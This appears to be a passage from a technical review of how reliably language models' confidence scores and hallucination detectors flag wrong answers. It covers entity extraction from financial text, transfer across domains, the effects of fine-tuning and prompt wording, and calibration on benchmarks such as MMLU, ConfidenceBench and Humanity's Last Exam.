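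The distance between training and test data also helps explain why several 2025 papers, including those by Shelmanov and colleagues, Obeso and colleagues, and Vazhentsev and colleagues, reported strong transfer. Stacey and colleagues surveyed this literature and found that no two papers tested on the same combination of new datasets, and that 54% tried only one type of shift. Favourable results often came from mild shifts or artificially generated test data. When Stacey and colleagues tested some of these methods themselves, most did poorly. Shelmanov's detector, for example, had a PRR of 0.63 on Llama's short answers when trained on the same dataset, and 0.17 when trained on the nine others. However, Stacey and colleagues scored whole answers with methods that Shelmanov's and Obeso's groups had built to flag individual claims or names in a text.

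Answer length seems to matter about as much as distance between domains. When answers were graded with AlignScore, every method was close to chance on long answers outside its training domain. Even within that domain, the middle-layer probe had only half the PRR on long answers that it had on short ones. A long answer usually mixes true and false statements but gets a single score. Srey and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring individual claims, and some of their probes trained on short benchmark questions still gave a usable signal on long texts.

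RAGTruth's questions and SQuAD look much alike, so neither distance nor length explains why the scores fail to transfer between them. However, the two datasets were labeled differently. Human annotators marked unsupported statements in RAGTruth, while LLaMA-3 70B compared the SQuAD answers with a reference. The switch from GPT-5 to AlignScore shows that changing the grader can have a large effect by itself. The change in labeling and the choice of layer together make near-random transfer much less surprising, though nobody has repeated the experiment with the same grader for both datasets.

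On new datasets, Alves and Vermeersch's probe clearly beat sequence probability, but Stacey and colleagues' probes lost to it, even those with the more robust design. The results may differ because Alves and Vermeersch's probe had about forty times as many training examples, faced a milder shift, and worked with a smaller model, whose token probabilities may be less informative about correctness. Stacey and colleagues also tried four times as much data, and their result is evidence against sample size as the main reason, but those 7,200 examples are still a tenth of what Alves and Vermeersch used. Running both sets of tests on the same model would resolve the disagreement.

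Grading some answers from the new domain may be easier for an operator than finding a probe that transfers. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 graded examples were enough to fit a useful probe from scratch. Setting a strict threshold takes more examples. If a gate accepts a fifth of the answers, 256 graded examples include only about 50 accepted ones, and if the true accuracy of accepted answers is 95%, the estimate of that accuracy has a standard error of three percentage points. That is too imprecise to reliably distinguish a gate that meets the 95% target from one that lets through twice as many errors.

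## Financial entity extraction, from company filings to news to tweets

Unlike a probe, sequence probability and self-consistency need no training on graded answers, but they depend on the model's own probabilities and samples, which still change with the text. In August 2026, Zheng and colleagues measured how reliable these scores remain across different kinds of text. They trained small models to find the names of people, organisations and places in US company filings, then tested them on filings, financial news and tweets.

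Researchers call this task named entity recognition. Given the invented sentence "Acme Corp. has hired Jane Lee to run its Boston office", the model should write:

`{"entities": [{"text": "Acme Corp.", "type": "ORG"}, {"text": "Jane Lee", "type": "PER"}, {"text": "Boston", "type": "LOC"}]}`

This format, JSON, is easy for other programs to read. A name counts as correct only if its wording and its type both match the human annotation, ignoring capitalization and surrounding punctuation. Writing "Acme" instead of "Acme Corp." counts as two errors, a false name and a missed one. If a sentence has no names, the correct output is an empty list.

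The main model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open Alibaba model with half a billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues trained it three times on the same 1,014 sentences from filings, using different random seeds, and averaged the results. They used another 150 sentences from filings to choose thresholds and other settings, which they fixed before testing. Each test set has about 300 sentences. The tweets cover general topics, and the researchers included them as an extreme case rather than as typical financial text.

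### Five scores for a name

Sequence probability here covers every output token, including brackets and quotation marks. What the paper calls token probability is the ordinary rather than the geometric average over the same tokens. Both produce one score per output, so all names in a sentence share it. Span probability uses only the tokens $T_e$ that spell the name $e$:

$$C_{\text{span}}(e) = \Bigl(\prod_{i \in T_e} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\Bigr)^{1/|T_e|}$$

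Type probability applies the same formula to the tokens of the label, such as "ORG". These four scores take almost no extra compute. Self-consistency takes much more, because it draws five further samples and counts how many contain the same name with the same type.

| Score | AUROC, filings | AUROC, news | AUROC, tweets | ECE, filings | ECE, news | ECE, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 | 0.512 | 0.593 | 0.586 |
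| Token probability | 0.823 | 0.666 | 0.605 | 0.531 | 0.615 | 0.611 |
| Span probability | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 | 0.362 | 0.407 | 0.370 |
| Type probability | 0.492 | 0.536 | 0.511 | 0.506 | 0.533 | 0.573 |
| Self-consistency | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 | 0.116 | 0.120 | 0.100 |

Sequence probability was best at separating correct from wrong names in filings, but its AUROC fell by about 0.2 on news and tweets. The AUROC of span probability fell by about half as much. Self-consistency hardly changed, though it started much lower. Type probability was close to chance on all three sets.

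Span probability clearly outperforms sequence probability on tweets, where their 95% intervals (0.695 to 0.748 and 0.594 to 0.656) do not overlap. On news, they differ by only 0.03, about as much as results vary between training runs.

The case for span probability is weaker with a larger model of 1.5 billion parameters, which Zheng and colleagues trained only once. The AUROC of span probability fell from 0.819 on filings to 0.638 on tweets, while that of sequence probability fell from 0.764 to 0.637. The paper says sequence probability degraded most steeply here too, but span probability fell more. Self-consistency was the best of the three on news (0.744) and tweets (0.663).

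Self-consistency also had by far the lowest ECE on all three sets, but ECE is an average and doesn't show where the scores fail. On news and tweets, accuracy rose with the score but then dropped in the highest-scoring group of names, which is the group that a gate with a strict threshold accepts. The model had wrongly labelled conspicuous capitalised words as people or organisations in all five samples, so these mistakes received the highest scores.

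### Formatting tokens hide doubt about the name

Zheng and colleagues suggest that sequence probability is weak because of JSON formatting. Once a model has learned the format, it gives brackets, quotation marks and field names a probability near 1, whatever the text is about. These tokens make up most of the output, so they pull the average up even when the model gives the name a low probability.

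Suppose every name has three tokens and every other token has a probability of 0.999. The outputs below would then get these scores.

| Output | Total tokens | Span probability of the least certain name | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fairly certain name | 20 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| One doubtful name | 20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| One doubtful name and two near-certain names (0.99 each) | 50 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

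In the first two rows, formatting compresses a gap of 0.45 in span probability to 0.09 in sequence probability. Compression alone would leave the AUROC unchanged because it preserves the ranking, but the ranking suffers when outputs differ in length or contain several names. For example, a single name with a span probability of 0.60 would have a sequence probability of 0.93 and rank below the more doubtful name in the last row. Tweets in the test set contain about two names each, compared with about one per sentence in filings and news, so this problem should be worst on tweets.

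The published results are consistent with compression. The large calibration gaps suggest that nearly all scores were too high, in which case the average score is roughly the share of extracted names that were correct plus the ECE. That share fell from 40.5% on filings to 30.8% on tweets. By this estimate, average span probability fell from 0.77 to 0.68, while average sequence probability fell only from 0.92 to 0.89.

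Formatting cannot be the whole explanation, however, because sequence probability was the best score on filings, which use the same JSON format. The tokens outside the names must have carried some useful information on filings that they no longer carried elsewhere. One possible source is the token after a name, where the model either closes the list or starts another entry, depending on whether it predicts more names. Testing other output formats would show how much the formatting matters, but Zheng and colleagues did not do this.

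Other studies support parts of this account. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, examined five open reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. In every model, formatting and punctuation tokens had higher average certainty than word tokens. In four of the five models, certainty measured on the final answer alone best separated correct from incorrect responses to the same question. When a word was split into several tokens, the later, more predictable ones also had higher certainty than the first, but removing them gave no consistent improvement.

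A score computed only from the extracted value ignores formatting, but that doesn't make it reliable. Kumar (2026, *Beyond Logprobs*) used GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, to extract fields from scanned invoices. On 267 test fields, the average log-probability of the value's tokens had an AUROC of 0.705 and an ECE of 0.245. Self-consistency over five samples had an AUROC of 0.744 and an ECE of 0.075. Kumar attributes many errors to text that is hard to read in the scan, which a model can misread with high confidence. He works for a company that processes financial documents, and he presents his own scoring method as a better alternative.

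Operators can use span probability only if the model provides token probabilities. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not provide them at the time of its tests. For the models that did, the average token probability over the whole output detected errors well in some cases and poorly in others. Goh and Mueller both work for Cleanlab, which develops a competing method.

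### What withholding answers achieves

A system can use the scores to accept or withhold individual names or whole sentences. To score a whole sentence, Zheng and colleagues used the lowest score among its extracted names, because one wrong name makes the sentence's result wrong. If the model returned an empty list, they used the sequence probability.

When no sentences were withheld, the model made at least one error in 34.3% of the filing sentences. Among the 40% with the highest span-based scores, that rate was below 2% in all three training runs. On news, the rate fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%, but only when the system withheld most sentences. On tweets, the model made errors in about 95% of sentences, and no score identified an error-free group large enough to be useful.

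Some of the success on filings probably comes from sentences where the model extracted nothing. Its recall (the share of annotated names that it found) was 34.7%, or about 102 of 295 names. These names can account for at most 102 of the roughly 196 sentences without errors, so the model must have returned an empty list for the other 94 or more. Recognising that a contract clause contains no names is useful, but easier than extracting names correctly.

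The results for individual names are weaker on filings and better on tweets than the results for whole texts. When the system kept only the 60% of names with the highest span probability, the share of correct names rose from 40.5% to 56.4% on filings, from 30.7% to 40.8% on news and from 30.8% to 42.7% on tweets. Span probability was therefore about as useful for ranking names on tweets as on news. Whole tweets fail more often because the model must get every name right. It found 23.7% of the names in tweets, so if its chances of finding each name were independent, it would find both names in a two-name tweet about 6% of the time.

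Far stronger models have the same problem. In Goh and Mueller's test on financial text, GPT-5 filled in 94.9% of the fields correctly but got all seven fields right in only 70.0% of documents. An operator who can accept some fields and send the rest to a reviewer will automate more work than one who must accept or reject a whole document.

Withholding low-scoring names also removes some invented ones, meaning names that do not appear in the source sentence. The third of names with the lowest span probability contained 61% of the invented names on filings and 67% on tweets, but only 39% on news, where the model invented names most often (8.2% of its output). If span probability were unrelated to invention, that third would contain 33% of the invented names.

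Low accuracy in a new domain limits what any gate can do, as it did with the probe's fixed threshold. Zheng and colleagues recommend first checking whether a text is too different from the training data and, if so, sending it straight to a person. They did not build or test such a check.

### A tagger with better scores in domain

Zheng and colleagues also trained BERT, the older and smaller type of language model that Kamath and colleagues used in 2020. BERT labels each word and writes no text, so it has no formatting tokens. Its confidence score for a name is the average probability of the labels chosen for the words in that name.

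On filings, BERT was much better than the 0.5B Qwen model at extracting names and ranking its answers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of extracted names that are correct with the share of annotated names that the model finds, was 70.3 out of 100, against 37.4 for Qwen. BERT's confidence score had an AUROC of 0.922, and 98.7% of the answers in the higher-scoring half were correct. The AUROC dropped to 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. This drop was the largest for any score in the experiment, and formatting cannot have caused it.

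BERT's calibration did not get worse, with an ECE of 0.102 on filings, 0.071 on news and 0.074 on tweets, so its scores fell roughly in line with its accuracy. But the scores were still of little use for identifying which names were wrong, and an operator who monitored only ECE would have missed this problem.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that Qwen, the weaker model, gives more useful confidence estimates under shift, but this doesn't make it the better choice on news. There, 39.1% of all the names BERT extracted were correct, while Qwen reached 40.8% only after dropping two fifths of its names. BERT also found about twice as many of the annotated names. On tweets, the two models extracted names about equally well, so Qwen's better ranking of names by confidence is an advantage. The comparison is approximate because BERT had to mark the exact position of each name, while Qwen only had to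 write the name.

### More than the domain changed

The three test sets also differ in how they were labelled. In *Domain Adaption of Named Entity Recognition to Support Credit Risk Assessment*, Salinas Alvarado, Verspoor and Baldwin (2015) built the filings collection from eight loan agreements and automatically labelled every occurrence of "lender" and "borrower" as a person, even though lenders are usually banks. This helps explain why people make up 68% of the names in the filings test set but only 24% in the news test set. In *Financial Named Entity Recognition*, Lu and Huo (2025) chose the news collection for their tests partly because of this imbalance.

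A model trained on these filings therefore learns a labelling rule that is wrong for news, and some of its confident mistakes may come from that rule rather than from unfamiliar language. The 1.5B model extracted names better from news (F1 of 52.1) than from filings (46.2), although it had trained only on filings. Salinas Alvarado and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in the other direction, with a tagger trained on general news that had an F1 of 83 on news and 17 on loan agreements.

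The samples are also small. Salinas Alvarado and colleagues reserved three of the eight agreements for testing. If the standard test set follows that division, the 299 filing sentences come from three contracts full of repeated legal wording, so the low error rate among trusted sentences may not hold for other filings. Zheng and colleagues used only the 628 of 2,807 tweets whose names all fit the three types. When they kept every tweet and ignored names of other types, the AUROC of span probability was almost the same (0.715 instead of 0.725).

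Both Qwen models are also tiny by current standards. Nobody has run the same three tests on a large model.

### Fine-tuning raises token probabilities

All these scores come from models that were fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of the task. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (April 2026) examined how fine-tuning changes confidence scores in six models with up to 14 billion parameters, using translation, SQuAD questions and school mathematics.

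Average token probability tended to rise during training, even for outputs that did not improve. Between the first pass through the training data and the end of training, Llama 3.1 8B's confidence score rose for 51% of its SQuAD answers while those answers got worse. The opposite happened for 12%. Scores based on agreement between samples more often became too low. Fine-tuning may therefore have caused some of the overconfidence that Zheng and colleagues found on filings, before any change of domain.

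The effect on ranking is harder to interpret because several of the twelve scores measure uncertainty, so they rise when a model is less sure, and the study did not reverse their sign. Across 216 combinations of score, model and task, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) fell after training in 112 (43 significantly) and rose in 104 (47 significantly). For BART, a small model from 2019, training on SQuAD raised the PRR of average token log-probability by 0.63 and lowered that of token entropy, a measure of uncertainty, by 0.64. Both scores had become better at identifying poor answers, but the study counts the first change as an improvement and the second as a decline.

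Average token log-probability is the logarithm of sequence probability, so it ranks answers in the same order. For this score alone, the PRR rose in 13 of the 18 model-task combinations, and four of the five declines were in mathematics. These results give little reason to think that fine-tuning generally ruins the ranking, though none of the tasks involved extracting names.

Fine-tuning may still make token probabilities harder to interpret in a new domain. On SQuAD and the mathematics problems, *Confident in a Confidence Score* found a small but significant tendency for confidence to be higher on questions that resembled the training data. A low score on a tweet could therefore partly reflect unfamiliar text rather than a wrong name. Zheng and colleagues did not report scores from before training, so their results cannot separate the two effects. Because training shifts the scores, an operator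 who fine-tunes a model again should choose a new threshold, even if the documents stay the same.

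## The stated confidence of frontier models across subject areas

Developers do not usually fit stated confidence to graded answers from one domain, as they do with a probe, so there is no original domain from which to measure a shift. But an operator still needs a confidence threshold, and a general-purpose assistant may get questions about law, chemistry and history, so it matters whether one threshold works for all of them.

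### Thirty-three models on exam questions

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models from six developers, ranging from Google's tiny Gemma 3 1B to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cacioli drew 1,500 questions from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with 250 for each of six subject groups. He prompted the models for a letter and a confidence from 0 (pure guess) to 100 (certain), without asking them to reason first. A guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a 0 on this scale does not mean a probability of zero, but this does not affect the AUROC.

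| Subject group | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation across models | Models with their highest AUROC here | Models with their lowest AUROC here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 0.112 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 0.079 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 0.124 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 0.080 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 0.089 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 0.100 | 2 | 7 |

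Stated confidence best separated right from wrong answers on applied and professional questions, such as those on law, medicine and accounting. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the separation was significantly better in this group than in every other group except factual recall, and no other differences between groups were significant. Yet models were least accurate on these questions, averaging 82.8%, compared with 92.2% in the humanities. Cacioli suggests, without testing the idea, that a professional question often depends on a specific fact that a model either has or lacks, while a formal problem allows plausible steps towards a wrong answer.

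The subjects that were hard to judge differed considerably from model to model. Kendall's W was 0.171, on a scale from close to 0 (unrelated rankings of the subjects) to 1 (the same ranking for every model). That corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.15 between two models. Part of the disagreement is probably noise, because good models make few mistakes on MMLU. Half of the 198 model-subject combinations contain 20 errors or fewer. When Cacioli split the questions at random into two halves, a model's pattern across subjects in one half barely predicted its pattern in the other (median correlation 0.16). He therefore warns against using his data to identify a single model's weak subjects.

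Some of the individual figures are weak evidence, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC on science questions. It was 0.485, with a 95% interval of 0.470 to 0.497, compared with 0.889 on applied questions. Cacioli concludes that sampling noise does not explain the difference, but the science figure is based on only seven errors. It is what one would expect if all seven errors and about 97% of the correct answers had the highest possible score. Resampling the errors would then always give seven identical scores, which makes the interval too narrow. Even if 30% of the model's errors in science normally had lower scores, a sample of seven errors would include none of those 8% of the time.

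A model's AUROC over all subjects was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between halves. This AUROC ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, a wider spread than between subjects. The quality of the ranking therefore depends more on the model than on the subject.

A newer model can have a higher AUROC because it assigns lower confidence to its wrong answers or because it no longer gives the wrong answers that had high confidence. Cacioli separated these causes by looking at questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of Gemma 3 27B's high-confidence errors, but its confidence still averaged 91 on the questions that only the newer model got wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected 35% of Opus 4.1's high-confidence errors, and its confidence was 8 points lower on the ones it still got wrong. Only the Opus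 update improved the confidence score itself.

Judging by Cacioli's averages, confidence scores would be less useful to a gate with one threshold in formal and scientific subjects. The gate's results also depend on how accurate the answers are before filtering. By the same odds calculation as for the probe, a gate must accept correct answers at 3.9 times the rate of wrong ones to reach 95% accuracy on applied questions, but only 1.6 times in the humanities. Applied questions therefore need a good ranking most, and they are also the group in which confidence ranks answers best. A threshold chosen on humanities questions could let through too many errors on applied ones.

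MMLU has been public for years, so training data may contain its questions and answers. A model is likely to state high confidence in an answer it has memorised, and its confidence may be less useful on new questions from the same subject.

### Missing scores that looked like low confidence

The first version of Cacioli's paper described GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, as a special kind of failure, with widely varying confidence and an AUROC of only 0.530. This result came from the program that extracted the scores, which entered 50 when it found no number in a response. It did this for 985 responses, 980 of them from GPT-oss-120B, which had not stated a readable confidence for 65% of the questions. On its 518 remaining usable responses, the model's AUROC is 0.800.

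Filling in missing scores with 50 can explain the size of the drop. The model was about 90% accurate whether or not it had stated a confidence, so a filled-in 50 gave almost no information about whether an answer was right. With 65% of the scores filled in, only about one in eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer had two stated scores to compare. If the AUROC was 0.8 for those pairs and 0.5 for all others, the overall AUROC would be 0.54.

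Cacioli withdrew the description and a claim, based on the same scores, that training methods matter more than size. The ranking of the six subject groups did not change. An operator who automates this kind of extraction can make the same mistake. A default value just above the threshold would be worse than 50, because the gate would accept every answer that lacks a score.

### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions that ffrench-Constant wrote and has not published, which avoids the problem of memorised answers. The questions cover spatial puzzles, high-precision calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times. The prompt explained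 that a confidence score of 25 means a random guess, so the scores can be read as probabilities.

The main measure is the Brier score. The paper's calibrated-random baseline is 0.1875, the expected score of a model that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. Five of the fifteen models did worse. The table shows those five, four other models, and a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. It also shows the Brier score each would have had by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence (the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition).

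| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
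| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. By Brier score alone this is a very thin result, since it ties with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.103 and comes second only before rounding. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Compared with a constant confidence, Claude's stated confidence lowered its Brier score by 0.079 and Gemini's by 0.040. Claude's scores therefore contained more information about which answers were right. Claude Opus 4.5 and standard GPT-5 show more plainly that accuracy and calibration can differ, because their accuracy is almost equal but Claude's ECE is twice as high.

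The calibrated-random baseline is a poor comparison for models that do not guess. Random guesses are wrong 75% of the time, which makes their results easier to predict than those of a model that is right about half the time. A fairer baseline is to give the same confidence for every question. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash do better than this baseline, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still do not.

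Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. An operator who takes its confidence scores literally will send more correct answers to reviewers than the target requires. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and words from books, but slightly underconfident about unknowable facts. Lowering all its scores would make its calibration worse on the unknowable facts. Underconfidence on those questions was common. Models stated about 25% confidence but chose the right option more often than that. The prompt may have encouraged this by giving 25 as the number for a guess.

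The benchmark has only 50 questions per category, all in English and by one writer, and other researchers cannot check them because they are private. A model is also more likely to be right by luck on multiple-choice questions than when asked for a diagnosis or a contract summary.

### Question difficulty or self-knowledge

A model's confidence scores can predict its errors without containing any information specific to that model. Suppose two models both say they can answer easy questions but not hard ones. Each model's confidence then predicts the other's results about as well as its own. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tried to separate the effect of general question difficulty from models' knowledge of their own abilities. They tested 20 models on six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

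The models gave yes-or-no judgements, such as whether they could answer a SQuAD question without seeing its passage. Moran and Whiting first asked whether one shared scale of difficulty could explain these judgements, with some models saying yes more readily than others. It largely could on SQuAD, since a single factor accounted for about 55% of the variation, but legal and general knowledge questions needed three or four factors. The statistical model fitted badly on mathematics and programming, so they treat those results as exploratory.

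They then compared models in pairs. For question $i$, let $c_i$ be 1 if a model says it can answer and 0 if not, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it answers correctly and 0 if not. For models $A$ and $B$, they calculated

$$\tau_{AB} = \tau_b\bigl(c_i^A - c_i^B,\; y_i^A - y_i^B\bigr)$$

where $\tau_b$ is Kendall's rank correlation with an adjustment for ties. Subtracting one model from the other removes whatever difficulty both perceive alike. A positive value means that when the models differ in confidence, the more confident one tends to do better. The average was only 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics.

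Moran and Whiting simulated fully private self-knowledge by moving each model's judgement and result, as a pair, to a random question. This preserved the match between a model's confidence and its results but broke any link to the difficulty that models share. On nearly every benchmark, the correlation was clearly higher in the shuffled data than in the real data, so most of the real match must come from shared difficulty.

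Even the small remaining correlation can arise without self-knowledge. A weak model that always predicts it will fail will look well calibrated next to a strong model that often predicts success, even if neither assesses individual questions. Moran and Whiting therefore compared only pairs with similar accuracy, and the correlation disappeared except on one set of mathematics problems, where it came from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model. The reasoning models had often solved the problem in the course of predicting whether they could. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge, because the model solves the problem instead of judging beforehand whether it can. The distinction hardly matters for a gate, as long as the score is accurate.

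The average judgement of all the models was also usually a better guide than a model's own. For each of seven combinations of model and benchmark, Moran and Whiting asked the model for its judgement 20 times and used the share of yes answers as its score. Averaging one judgement from every model gave a higher AUROC than this score in six cases and an AUROC 0.002 lower in the seventh. On SQuAD, for example, the AUROC was 0.622 for Claude 3 Haiku's own score and 0.750 for the average.

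Given these results, a threshold on stated confidence can send generally hard questions to reviewers, but it may miss questions that most models answer correctly and the model in use gets wrong. The evidence for this is somewhat indirect, because a threshold uses a number that the model gives after answering, while Moran and Whiting asked for a single yes or no, mostly before the model had tried to answer. The models they questioned 20 times were also old or small, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

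### Equivalent prompts, different decisions

The wording of the request changes the confidence score even when the answer stays the same. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues measured this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (September 2026), using 99 trivia questions with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They showed each model its own earlier answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. They then paraphrased the request and asked again. Finally, they asked for the probability that the answer was incorrect and subtracted it from one.

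| Model | New wording | Average change in score | Answers that crossed a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability of being incorrect | 0.043 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability of being incorrect | 0.066 | 6.1% |

A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would therefore have treated between four and nine of the 99 answers differently. The paraphrase also changed how well the scores ranked the answers, raising DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 and lowering Claude's from 0.959 to 0.927. Meyer and colleagues could not switch off random sampling in Claude's interface and did not repeat the original wording as a control, so some of Claude's changes may be due to chance.

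The timing of the confidence request had a larger effect on DeepSeek. Its ECE was 0.029 when it stated its confidence along with the answer, but when it judged the same answers in a second call, its confidence averaged 77.6% although 90.9% of the answers were correct. An operator who edits the confidence request or moves it to a separate call should choose the threshold again.

Cacioli's data suggest that a larger change of format can alter which models appear trustworthy. Twenty of the models had also taken a test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer. There was no correlation between how well those choices separated right from wrong answers and the AUROC of stated confidence on MMLU. The two tests also used different questions, so the format may not be the only cause.

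### Overconfidence on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, most of them not multiple choice. The official results table, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives each model's calibration error based on its stated confidence. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so it weights large gaps more heavily than ECE does. On 24 November 2026, the errors ranged from 20 to 89 percentage points. The most accurate model got 54.8% of the questions right and had an error of 39 points. Two models with nearly equal accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, had errors of 20 and 51 points.

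The leading models on ConfidenceBench have large calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which copied the official figures in February 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking switched on at 34.4% accuracy with a calibration error of 46, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 45.9% with an error of 50. The published error does not show its direction, but Claude was almost certainly overconfident, because its average confidence cannot be 46 points below an accuracy of 34%. The same model was underconfident in every category of ConfidenceBench, so raising its confidence scores to correct for that would make them less accurate on Humanity's Last Exam.

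The organisers considered only questions that several leading models had failed, which exaggerates this contrast because it favours questions with a tempting wrong answer. Some reference answers may also be wrong, in which case a confident correct answer counts as overconfidence. The Wikipedia article reports an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Meyer and colleagues also found correct answers marked wrong, on a small scale, when they checked the automatic grading. Correcting the grades and dropping one disputed question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 90.9%.

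Neither Cacioli nor ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested any Claude model later than Opus 4.7, and newer models may behave differently. The official table lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 with an accuracy of 46.1% but no calibration error.

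## Reasoning and non-reasoning models compared on stated confidence

Cacioli asked models for a letter and a number without telling them to reason first. Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write a long chain of thought before they answer, in which they try alternatives, check results and revise earlier steps. Two research groups tested whether this makes stated confidence more reliable, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found reasoning models better calibrated than non-reasoning models. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found reasoning models overconfident, and more so when they reasoned longer.

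### Pairs of models from the same family

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families. All the models are open and have about 32 billion parameters. For example, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct both derive from Qwen2.5-32B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions with short answers. The other four datasets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two collections of hard multiple-choice questions.

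The researchers used the same prompt to instruct all models to reason step by step to an answer, assess their confidence in it, and choose one of ten confidence classes, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The non-reasoning models therefore also reasoned, but more briefly and linearly. Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence without further prompting, so the researchers inserted a sentence that made them do it.

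The factual questions matter most here because reasoning hardly improves accuracy on them, so a better score does not come only from better answers.

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, NonambigQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
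| GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

The reasoning model GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than the non-reasoning GLM-4 on NonambigQA, but its confidence was better calibrated and better at ranking answers. On TriviaQA, the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence classes, while the reasoning model R1-Distill spread its scores more widely.

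Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model had the better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons (six models on six datasets). Their detailed results support 32, because R1-Distill also had a worse ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct on MMLU-Pro mathematics (0.105 against 0.094). QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode have identical figures on all six datasets, probably because of a copying error. Excluding one of them leaves 26 out of 30.

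The three exceptions that Yoon and colleagues acknowledge all concern AUROC on multiple-choice questions. The non-reasoning models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was not and they had to choose the nearest one. Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage, but it is legitimate for a gate, because a result that matches no option is a sign of error. The advantage disappears when questions have no options.

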